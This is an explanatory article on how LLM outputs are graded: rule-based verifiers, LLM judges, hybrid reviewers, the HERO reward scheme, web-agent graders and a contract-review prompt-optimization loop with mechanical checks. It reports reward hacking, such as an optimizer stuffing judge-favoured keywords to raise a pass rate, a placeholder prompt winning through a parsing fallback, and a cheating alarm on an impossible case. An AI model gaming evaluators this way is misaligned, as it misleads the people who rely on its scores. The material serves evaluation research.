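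Newer rules still reject trivial variations. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, and ran four checkers on the results. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites in formats they were meant to handle. For Math-Verify's default configuration, 93% of the failures came from whitespace and punctuation. Real answers don't contain these variations in the same proportions, so the figures don't measure how many points a model would lose, but they suggest that developers should clean up the text before they pay for a model to review it.

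### How many correct answers the rules accept

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets and collected 8,000 answers from four models. GPT-4o labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference answer. Two people checked 1,000 labels, including some from a general-science set, and agreed with GPT-4o almost every time.

The researchers then tested three rule-based verifiers on the answers of the strongest of the four models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. These are the shares of correct answers that each rule accepted:

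| Rule | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

The Verl rule mostly matches text, while the other two interpret LaTeX. On the mathematics sets, all three had a precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) of about 99% or more.

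Math-Verify accepted an average of 92% of the correct answers from the two models that reason at length, a smaller share than it accepted from weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to complex problems, which only strong models solve and whose answers are harder for a rule to compare. A rule that seems adequate for current models may therefore underrate stronger ones.

### A model that reviews only the rejections

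In Huang and colleagues' hybrid, Math-Verify grades every answer first, and its acceptances are final. If it rejects an answer, a language model compares the answer with the reference and can overturn the rejection. An answer therefore passes if either check accepts it.

The table averages the results over the four mathematics sets. The small reviewer is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a general model. The trained reviewer, general-verifier, is the same size, but its developers trained it to check answers.

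| Verifier | Accepted answers that were correct | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 99.5% | 92.9% |
| Small reviewer alone | 97.5% | 76.1% |
| Math-Verify, then small reviewer | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| Math-Verify, then trained reviewer | 99.1% | 98.8% |

The small reviewer would be a poor replacement for the rule because it rejects nearly a quarter of the correct answers, partly because it overthinks easy cases. It still helps as a reviewer, since it can't undo the rule's acceptances. The gain of about three points is less attractive on Skywork-OR1, the hardest set, where the share of correct answers accepted rose from 87.7% to 90.3% but precision fell from 98.8% to 95.4%.

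Huang and colleagues also used these verifiers to reward Qwen2.5-7B in reinforcement learning. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 41.0 before training, 55.0 after training with Math-Verify and 57.3 with the small reviewer added. The review made training take 25.7% longer. The trained reviewer led to a score of 57.0, despite its much better accuracy on a fixed set of answers. These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so differences of a point or two may be partly luck.

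Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, collected about 226,000 answers that another rule, Prime Verifier, had rejected, and asked two language models to regrade them. Both models judged 87,000 of the answers correct, or 38.5%. A manual check of 200 of these found only one that was wrong. The most common cause of the mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation.

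The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were wrong, not the share of correct answers that the rule rejected. The latter also depends on how many correct answers the rule accepted.

False rejects can remove the training signal altogether. GRPO, the training method described earlier, learns nothing from a problem if all the answers to it get the same reward. Early in one training run, Prime Verifier found no correct answer for 50% of the problems, while the language models found none for 35%. The model being trained had solved each of the other 15% at least once but got no credit.

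Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TinyV, to review Prime Verifier's rejections. Using it in training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on four benchmarks from 51.8 to 54.5 and made training only 6% slower. Most of the gain came from a 10-point rise on one benchmark whose answers are hard to check. The test favoured TinyV, because the training set contained only problems on which the rule had wrongly rejected an answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong model verifier matters more when the training answers are harder to check.

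Running the rule first sometimes saves the model little grading. In *StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark based on textbooks, the rule accepted only 739 of 6,720 answers from Qwen3-8B, so a model had to grade the other 89%. The model accepted 1,753 of those, which raised the overall pass rate from 11% to 37%. If the model's verdicts were right, the rule had accepted fewer than 30% of the correct answers.

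Developers can reduce the number of reviews by improving the rule. *AutoVerifier* (2026) describes a system that turns recurring errors into rules in code, which people can inspect, and leaves unresolved cases to a model.

### Which verdict should be final

Suppose a false accept costs c_A and a false reject costs c_R. A model reviews the rule's rejections and overturns some of them. Let p be the share of the overturned rejections that were mistakes by the rule. Each overturned rejection then saves c_R with probability p and costs c_A with probability 1 − p. Ignoring the price of the model calls, the review is worthwhile if

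p c_R > (1 − p) c_A, or equivalently c_A/c_R < p/(1 − p)

Across Huang and colleagues' four sets, the small reviewer's p averaged 0.68 on the answers that Math-Verify had rejected. The review therefore helps as long as a false accept is less than about 2.1 times as bad as a false reject. For the trained reviewer, whose p averaged 0.90, the limit is 9 times.

In the invented example at the start, with rule R and judge J, the review rescued 17 sound outputs and readmitted 18 faulty ones. That is worthwhile only if a false accept is at least slightly less harmful than a false reject. If every rejection is right, as when the rule rejects only blank proofs, p is zero and a review can only do harm.

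The same reasoning applies to reviewing the rule's acceptances, as happens when either check may reject. Let q be the share of the newly rejected outputs that are faulty. The review is worthwhile if

c_A/c_R > (1 − q)/q

Of 1,000 answers that Math-Verify has accepted, about 5 are wrong. Judge J, which misses 30% of faulty outputs and rejects 5% of sound ones, would remove 3 or 4 of the wrong answers and about 50 correct ones. Using J to review accepted answers would be justified only if a false accept were at least about 14 times as harmful as a false reject.

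If 200 of 1,000 outputs that have passed a schema check contain a wrong value, the same judge would remove 140 of the faulty outputs and 40 sound ones. Using it is worthwhile even if a false accept is only a third as bad as a false reject.

A wrong answer rarely matches a reference by accident, but a correct one can easily fail to match because it is written differently. Acceptance by a reference match should therefore be final, while a model reviews the rejections. A schema check needs the reverse, because a wrong value can easily have the right form, but a program can't use output it can't read. If both of a rule's verdicts are reliable, no model needs to review either.

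An answer that a rule matches to the reference can still be wrong. One of Xin's checkers compared numbers with a relative tolerance of 0.01%, so it accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000. It accepted all 206 answers that were off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none of the 1,081 with smaller references. This pattern would not be visible in the average false-accept rate of 16%. Before making a rule's acceptance final, a developer should test the rule on near misses for references of different sizes.

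The harm from each kind of error also depends on how the grader is used. On a leaderboard, false accepts and false rejects both distort the score. In training, a false reject usually wastes a good example, while a false accept rewards a bad one. A model in training can also learn to exploit a model verifier's weaknesses, so its reward rises without real improvement. *StudyBench* uses both stages for its leaderboard but offers only the rule as a training reward.

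### Current error rates

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, concludes that answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language models mostly err by accepting wrong ones. But unit tests, which are also fixed rules, often accept wrong programs because they test too few cases, and some model verifiers reject far more than they should.

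The last column of the table is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. A judge's errors multiply the difference between two systems' pass rates by this factor. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) show in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that random errors multiply the difference in expected reward between correct and wrong answers by the same factor. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, gives each answer a numerical score, so the developer has to choose a threshold for acceptance.

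| Verifier and test | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| A language model on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM on artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| AceMath-7B-RM on hard-to-check answers, threshold 7 | 18.1% | 37.6% | 0.44 |
| AceMath-7B-RM on hard-to-check answers, threshold 1 | 46.4% | 8.3% | 0.45 |
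| The best of three rules on the same hard-to-check answers | 0% | 31.6% | 0.68 |

The figures for MATH-500 and the corrupted answers are from Gupta and Joshi's synthesis, and those for hard-to-check answers are from Tao and colleagues.

AceMath-7B-RM rejected 39.2% of correct answers in one test and 8.3% in another. The threshold explains only part of the difference. At threshold 7, the verifier rejected nearly as many correct answers as in the test with artificially corrupted answers, but it accepted nine times the share of wrong ones. Artificial errors may be easier to spot than models' own errors. A developer who treated the 2.0% acceptance rate for corrupted answers as a general property of this verifier would be badly misled.

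On MATH-500, having the language model review the rule's rejections would make grading worse. The rule rejects every wrong answer, so all of them would go to the model, which accepts 33.6%. Even if the model accepted every correct answer that the rule had rejected, the difference between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers would be 0.66, compared with 0.90 for the rule alone. The hybrid therefore needs a reviewer that rarely accepts wrong answers.

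Two verifiers with the same remaining difference may not be equally good for training. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on code generation in which random errors reduced the factor to 0.3. The trained model scored 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when most errors were false rejects, and 14.6 when most were false accepts.

### HERO: a reward model within limits set by the rule

Tao and colleagues' method, HERO, uses a model's opinion without letting it overturn the rule. The rule first divides the answers to a problem into accepted and rejected groups. A reward model then scores them, and HERO rescales the scores within each group. For an answer with score s, let

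z = (s − lowest score in the group) / (highest score in the group − lowest score in the group)

The reward is −α + 2αz for a rejected answer and 1 − β + 2βz for an accepted one. The settings α and β control how much the reward model's scores count. With both at 0.1, five invented answers would get these rewards:

| Rule's verdict | Reward model's score | HERO's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 6 | 1.1 |
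| Accept | 2 | 0.9 |
| Reject | 9 | 0.1 |
| Reject | 5 | 0 |
| Reject | 1 | −0.1 |

The rejected answer with a score of 9 may be correct but written in an unusual form. Whenever α and β add up to less than 1, HERO ranks it above the other rejected answers but below every accepted one. HERO therefore only reduces the penalty for a false rejection, while Huang and colleagues' hybrid can overturn the rejection.

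HERO helps most when the rule rejects every answer to a problem. The rule alone would then give GRPO nothing to learn from, but HERO still ranks the answers. A possible drawback is that the rescaling stretches even a tiny difference in scores across the full range, so it can turn noise into a ranking. HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers. On two benchmarks with hard-to-check answers, it averaged 66.3 with HERO, 57.1 with the rule alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. On four benchmarks with easily checked answers, the averages were 62.0, 58.3 and 56.4. GPT-4o graded the hard-to-check answers, so those scores include its errors. When the training answers were also hard to check, HERO had a smaller advantage over the rule on the hard-to-check benchmarks,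 averaging 56.5 against 54.2. A second, weaker model scored two to seven points higher on those benchmarks with HERO than with the rule, depending on the training data.

The scores within the rejected group mattered more than those within the accepted group. Ranking the rejected answers while giving every accepted answer the same reward raised the result on hard-to-check answers from 62.2 to 68.4. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the variety of mistakes the model can learn from. One would also expect this gain if some of the rejected answers were correct. A reward model ten times larger brought no clear improvement.

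### Unreadable answers and web agents

Sometimes a rule returns no result. One of Xin's checkers crashed or timed out on 12.7% of the harmless rewrites but accepted all the others. Counting these failures as rejections would make the comparison look too strict, when the problem is in the parsing.

*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tests what models know about English and Kiswahili for teaching young children to read. For multiple-choice questions, code searches each reply for the chosen letter using six text patterns. If it finds a letter, it grades the answer, and that grade is final whether the answer is accepted or rejected. Claude Sonnet 5 reads the reply only if no pattern matches, and decides whether it indicates the correct letter. Answers that remain unreadable don't count towards the score.

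About 90% of the models never needed this fallback, but it changed some scores considerably. On the English questions, the harness could grade 103 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers without it, and 95 of those were correct. The fallback recovered the 34 answers the harness couldn't read, all of them correct, for a final score of 94.2%. Counting those 34 as wrong would have given 69.3%, and leaving them out would have given 92.2%. Leaving out unreadable answers would have changed Qwen3-1.7B's score more, from 48.9% to 53.6%, because only 15 of its 40 were correct.

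Rules for web agents reject many successes, and their acceptances are less reliable than in mathematics. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 trajectories from five benchmarks. The benchmarks' own rules accepted only 55.9% of the successful trajectories, and 16.2% of the trajectories they accepted were failures. One question asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent replied in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, and the rule rejected the answer because it required the park's name alone.

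None of the 12 judges reached a precision of 70%. These are the success rates on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The rules and the judge both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, contrary to the experts.

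Having this judge review the rules' rejections wouldn't solve the problem. For every 100 successful runs across the benchmarks, the rules accepted about 56 of them, plus 11 failures, while the judge accepted 83, plus 36 failures. If a run passed whenever either accepted it, at least 119 runs would pass for every 100 successes. Precision would be at most 74%, compared with 84% for the rules alone. The judges in this test are now old, and a stronger one might do better. For the question about Maine, a simpler fix is to extract the park's name before comparing it, although code that only searched for the name would also accept "It is not Acadia National Park".

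## Contract review: automatic prompt improvement with the judge as adviser

In the mathematics hybrids, a model could overturn a rule's rejection. For software that rewrites its own prompts, however, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) recommends that no model be able to approve a change that code has rejected. The paper is a field report on ten evaluation suites, nine for legal and commercial document review and one for code quality.

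### How a prompt optimizer works

A prompt optimizer is a language model that rewrites another model's instructions to raise its score. The harness runs the system on a set of cases and scores the outputs. The optimizer reads the failures and proposes a change to the prompt, and the harness runs the cases again. If the new prompt scores better, it replaces the old one, and the loop repeats. Suppose an agent overlooks contract clauses that renew automatically. The optimizer adds "Flag any clause that renews without notice", and the agent passes 13 of 17 cases instead of 12, so the new instruction stays in the prompt.

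*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes two current optimizers that differ in what they keep. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts, including some that do best on only a few tasks. SkillOpt accepts an edit only if it beats the best score so far. Both assume that a gain on the test cases predicts a gain on new ones, an assumption that can hold only if the scores are right.

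A scoring error does more harm in an optimization loop than in a single evaluation, because the optimizer keeps changes that score better because of the error. In one of Wahi's runs, a bug in the software that imported human labels had marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the judge followed the label and counted this as a mistake. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

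Wahi ran loops of this kind on agents that review documents, and a simpler one on a judge that rates code repositories from 1 to 5. In the simpler loop, the optimizer rewrites the judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings.

### A broken prompt that won

An early prototype of the judge's loop went wrong like this:

1. The optimizer replaced the judge's entire rubric with the placeholder `[...Core Rubrics...]`.
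2. The judge, with nothing to grade against, replied in prose that contained none of the expected JSON fields.
3. The harness failed to parse the replies, caught the errors and recorded a 3 for every quality, without any warning.
4. The mean absolute error, which is the average distance from the human ratings, fell from 0.96 to 0.92.
5. The loop promoted the placeholder prompt as the best candidate.

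Only a human audit caught the fault.

A constant rating can beat a judge that knows something, as these invented ratings show:

| Repository | Human | Judge | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Mean absolute error | | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The judge rates the good repositories above the weak ones, but its ratings are too high. Subtracting one point from each would cut its error to 0.2. No such correction would help the constant, which gives every repository the same rating. Exact agreement wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because the constant matches one human rating and the judge matches none.

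The constant with the smallest mean absolute error is the median of the human ratings, so a default in the middle of the scale is often close to the best constant. A loop should therefore compute the best constant's error and require every candidate to beat it. The prototype's original judge had an error of 0.96, which was worse than giving every item a 3.

Checking the scores themselves would also have worked. Before comparing judges of dental feedback, DeShong and colleagues audited the raw scores for missing, off-scale, duplicated and constant values. A column of 3s would fail the last of these checks. If the harness falls back to 3 on only some replies, the scores would pass it, so the harness also has to record each parsing failure when it happens.

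The judge was the system under test in this loop, so its unreadable replies should have counted as wrong answers, as they would under UK AISI's scoring policy, not as missing verdicts. The harness could have scored each unreadable reply as the rating farthest from the human one, which on a five-point scale is always at least two points away. The placeholder prompt would then have had an error of at least 2 and lost easily. Excluding unreadable replies from the score would have been risky, because a prompt could then win by producing them on the hard cases.

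### Parsing faults in other harnesses

Made-up scores are common in published benchmarks too. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) examines the scoring code of eight multiple-choice benchmarks for models that interpret images. When the code can't find the chosen option in a model's reply, six of the eight benchmarks supply one anyway, either the option with the most similar spelling, a random option or "yes". In one test, a model was asked whether an industrial part was defective and replied "The object is a nail." The code matched this to "Yes" and marked it correct.

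On that benchmark, Llama 3.2 11B scored 74.1% with the spelling match and 52.2% when the same unreadable answers counted as wrong. Three other models always named an option, so their scores didn't change. A developer who tests only such models won't notice the fault. Hasan and Lwowski recommend publishing how often the code falls back on a default. In a prompt optimizer, a sudden rise in that rate would be a good reason to reject the new prompt.

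A parser can also misread replies without raising an error. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a judge that answered CORRECT or INCORRECT and a parser that searched for "CORRECT" first. Since "INCORRECT" contains that string, the parser counted every rejection as an acceptance. The researchers noticed only because they had read transcripts in which the model was plainly wrong, which made the totals impossible.

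Wahi also saw the reverse of the placeholder incident, in which correct work scored nothing. A change to the prompt asked the agent for a "list of findings" instead of a single object. With invented content, the difference looks like this:

```
expected: {"violation": true, "span": "renews automatically"}
returned: [{"violation": true, "span": "renews automatically"}]
```

The agent returned correct classifications in a valid JSON list, but the scoring script called `.get()`, which Python lists don't have, and crashed. Depending on the harness, this either stopped the whole run or produced a pass rate of 0%, after which the loop discarded a sound change. Rejecting the list may be right if another program needs an object. But a score of 0% suggests that the agent can no longer review contracts, while a schema error would have shown the developer that only the format had changed.

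### Discarded errors praised as "defensive"

The judge of code quality also made mistakes when its replies parsed perfectly. One library contained production credentials and discarded every parsing error, in the manner of this invented fragment:

```
try: parse(line)
except Exception: pass
```

The judge gave the library 4 out of 5 and described the error handling as "defensive". It had evidently identified the construct and what it did, so an instruction to read more carefully would probably not have helped. The harness that turned parsing errors into 3s had much the same flaw in its error handling. In another repository, a service allocated memory in a busy loop and never released it, so it would crash under sustained load. The judge gave it 4 for robustness, and the human expert gave it 1.

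In contract review, a judge treated a minor fault as more serious than a major one. A clause contained a stray semicolon and an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal. The agent flagged the term, but the judge failed the agent for not flagging the semicolon.

An optimizer can find and exploit such preferences without any hint that they exist. One of Wahi's optimizers found that a judge of written explanations favoured certain keywords, so it made the agent open every explanation with boilerplate full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding faulty clauses.

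### Six rounds of calibration

Wahi tried to fix the code-quality judge by rewriting its prompt, and measured its agreement with reference ratings of 54 repositories after each change:

| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (original rubric) | 25 of 54 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions to reduce leniency | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | A cap on the score for memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
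| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | A cap for event subscriptions left open | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

The last round left every word of the rubric alone and only swapped the order of two fields in the reply:

```
before: {"score": 4, "rationale": "..."}
after:  {"rationale": "...", "score": 2}
```

A language model writes from left to right, so its score can depend on its reasoning only if the reasoning comes first. If the score comes first, the model can only justify it afterward. Wahi concludes more broadly that a judge may ignore advice in a rubric but can't base a rationale on a score it hasn't written yet.

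The percentages make the gain look larger than it is. The judge matched five more ratings than in round 5, and only three more than with the original rubric. Even if the new order had corrected five ratings without making any others wrong, a result that one-sided would occur by chance about one time in 16. The average error also fell, which suggests an improvement, but each figure comes from a single run.

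The reference ratings are another weakness. Senior engineers rated 15 of the 54 repositories. A model rated the other 39, after Wahi had tuned it to come within 0.3 points of the engineers on average. The table therefore mostly measures agreement with another model. A judge prompt tuned on a subset of 15 matched 12 of those 15 ratings (80%), but only 28 of all 54. If the subset was part of the 54, the prompt matched 16 of the other 39 (41%). Overfitting probably explains some of that gap, and the change of labeller may explain some of it too.

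Other studies mostly favour putting the reasoning before the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had judges compare pairs of summaries that sometimes carried false labels about who or what had written them. The labels influenced the judges less when the judges had to write down their evidence, with quotations, before scoring and could not then edit it. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports that judges generally became less consistent when they gave no explanation before the verdict, although a few of the strongest models held steady or improved slightly on hard comparisons.

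Models that reason at length before they reply may gain less from the change, since they do much of their thinking before writing either field. Testing both orders on a few dozen labelled outputs takes little effort, so there is little reason to assume which one works better.

### The acceptance rule and the four checks

Wahi's system for improving agents divides the work among four components. A model called the Critic diagnoses failures, and another called the Optimizer drafts a patch. A third model, the Teacher, acts as a judge and grades the patch's text. The Orchestrator, the only component with tools, runs the tests and code checks and applies the patches that pass.

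Let S be the current prompt and p the patch. M(p) is 1 if the patch passes every mechanical check and 0 otherwise, T(p) is 1 if the Teacher approves, and R is the pass rate on the training cases. The Orchestrator applies the patch only if

M(p) × T(p) = 1

and keeps it only if

R(S + p) ≥ R(S)

The Teacher can block a patch, but it can't approve one that the code has rejected. Unlike SkillOpt, this rule also keeps a patch that leaves the pass rate unchanged, so instructions that do nothing can slowly accumulate in a prompt.

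| Mechanical check | What it rejects |
|---|---|
| Example cap | More than one new example |
| Edit cap | More than two edits to the instructions, or five if the Critic has called for restructuring |
| Tool-leak scan | New text that tells the agent to read files, browse, run commands or call outside services |
| Parse and contract | A patch after which the prompt no longer parses or declares a different output format |

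The caps limit how fast a prompt can overfit to its test cases. The tool-leak scan matters because many of the agents run without tools. One prompt told its agent to read a reference file that wasn't available, and four test cases timed out. Adding an instruction below that line not to call tools when there were none fixed only two of the cases. Putting nearly the same instruction at the top of the section, marked as taking priority, fixed all four.

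The main reason to check patches with code before the Teacher reviews them is that the Optimizer writes them to win the Teacher's approval. After a rejection, the Optimizer gets up to three attempts and can use the objections to its earlier drafts. A patch that succeeds on the third attempt may be better, or may just suit this Teacher better. If a patch contains too many examples, the Optimizer can pass a code check that counts them only by removing examples, however persuasive the wording is.

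Code can't do the Teacher's job, however. Suppose a patch adds a maximum contract length of 24 months. The limit will hold for new contracts if it comes from a professional standard, but it may not if the Optimizer inferred it from three failing cases. The wording could be identical either way, so the Teacher needs information about the standard to distinguish the two cases. Wahi reports no test of how often it does so correctly.

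### Thirteen interventions in about fifty iterations

| Reason for the intervention | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The patch told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The patch added too many examples | 2 |
| The optimizer replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| An agent passed a case designed to be impossible | 1 |

The six patches that caused regressions had passed every mechanical check, and the Teacher had approved them all. The regressions showed up only when the suite was rerun. In the worst case, the pass rate fell from 88.9% to 33.3%. On the smallest suite, which has nine cases, that would be a drop from eight passes to three. Neither the mechanical checks nor the Teacher's review involves running an agent with the new prompt, so they could not be expected to catch every regression. The Teacher's error rates are unknown without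 the total number of patches it approved or rejected.

The table slightly overstates how well the mechanical checks worked. It counts the placeholder incident, although by Wahi's account the loop promoted that prompt and a person caught it. It also counts the impossible case, which was an alarm about cheating and revealed a fault that was not in a patch. That leaves five rejections by the mechanical checks. Two were for excess examples, and they happened because the Optimizer's instructions allowed three new examples but the check allowed only one. The other three, for patches that mentioned tools, were the only clear successes.

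The table lists no cases for the edit cap and no clear case for the parse check. The argument for the parse check rests on the earlier incidents, which are good reasons to have it. The rerun can't replace this check, because the placeholder prompt won on that kind of measurement.

### What each gate costs

Wahi recorded the full cost of one run on the largest suite, which has 100 contract cases:

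| Gate | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Mechanical checks | Practically nothing |
| The Teacher's review | Tens of thousands of tokens at most |
| Rerunning the suite | Tens of millions of tokens |

The exchange between Critic, Optimizer and Teacher took about 15,000 tokens, while running the suite took about 45 million, or 3,000 times as many. The cycle lasted 14 minutes, most of it spent on the evaluation. In the earlier examples, running code first saved calls to a judge. Here a judge's call also uses few tokens, and the saving comes from avoiding a rerun of the suite. The Teacher saves at least as many tokens as it uses if it stops one bad patch in 3,000.

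The same figures are a reason not to let the Teacher overturn the code's rejections. Suppose a false reject leads to another draft, which uses 15,000 tokens, and a false accept wastes a run of the suite, which uses 45 million. By the formula for reviewing a rule's rejections, the review would be worthwhile only if more than 99.97% of the rejections that the Teacher overturned were mistakes. A smaller suite would lower this threshold, but a suite of 17 cases would still require about 99.8% if each case used the same number of tokens.

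The gates rejected nothing in the run that Wahi measured, as is the case in most iterations. The checks are still easy to justify because they add almost no overhead.

### Keeping the rules up to date

The mismatch over examples arose because the Optimizer's instructions and the checks were in different files. The instructions allowed four edits and three examples per patch, while the checks allowed two edits and one example. An Optimizer that did exactly as told could fail a test it had never heard of. The harm was slight, since a rejection only costs a retry, but it is easy to avoid by writing each limit once:

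```
LIMITS = {"edits": 2, "examples": 1}
instructions = (f"Make at most {LIMITS['edits']} edits. "
                f"New examples allowed: {LIMITS['examples']}.")
too_many = len(patch.examples) > LIMITS["examples"]
```

The paper itself makes a similar slip. Its specification limits the held-out test set to eight cases, but the largest suite had 19 held-out cases.

The tool-leak scan needs more regular attention because it matches only the phrasings on its list. It might catch "Open the playbook file" but miss "Base your answer on the playbook's current wording", which could send an agent looking for the same file. Adding phrasings can also make the scan reject sensible instructions. If the list included the word "search", the scan would reject "Flag any clause that lets the landlord search the premises".

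Small samples make the gate that reruns the suite less reliable. The suites have between 9 and 100 cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite typically moved the result by up to one case. On a suite of 17, one case is six percentage points, so the gate can discard a harmless patch or keep a slightly harmful one. The best evidence that improvements carry over to new cases comes from the largest suite, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 on the held-out ones. The held-out gain is only two of 19 cases, which is weak support for any claim about generalisation, although Wahi considers such a close match unlikely to be a coincidence.

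All of this evidence comes from one author, who used one unnamed family of models on internal systems that outsiders can't inspect. The paper doesn't compare the loop with one that lacked the checks, so it doesn't establish how many bad prompts the checks prevented overall. The incidents are easier to use than the statistics, because a developer can recreate them in an afternoon by giving the judge an empty rubric or returning a list where the harness expects an object, then checking the score.
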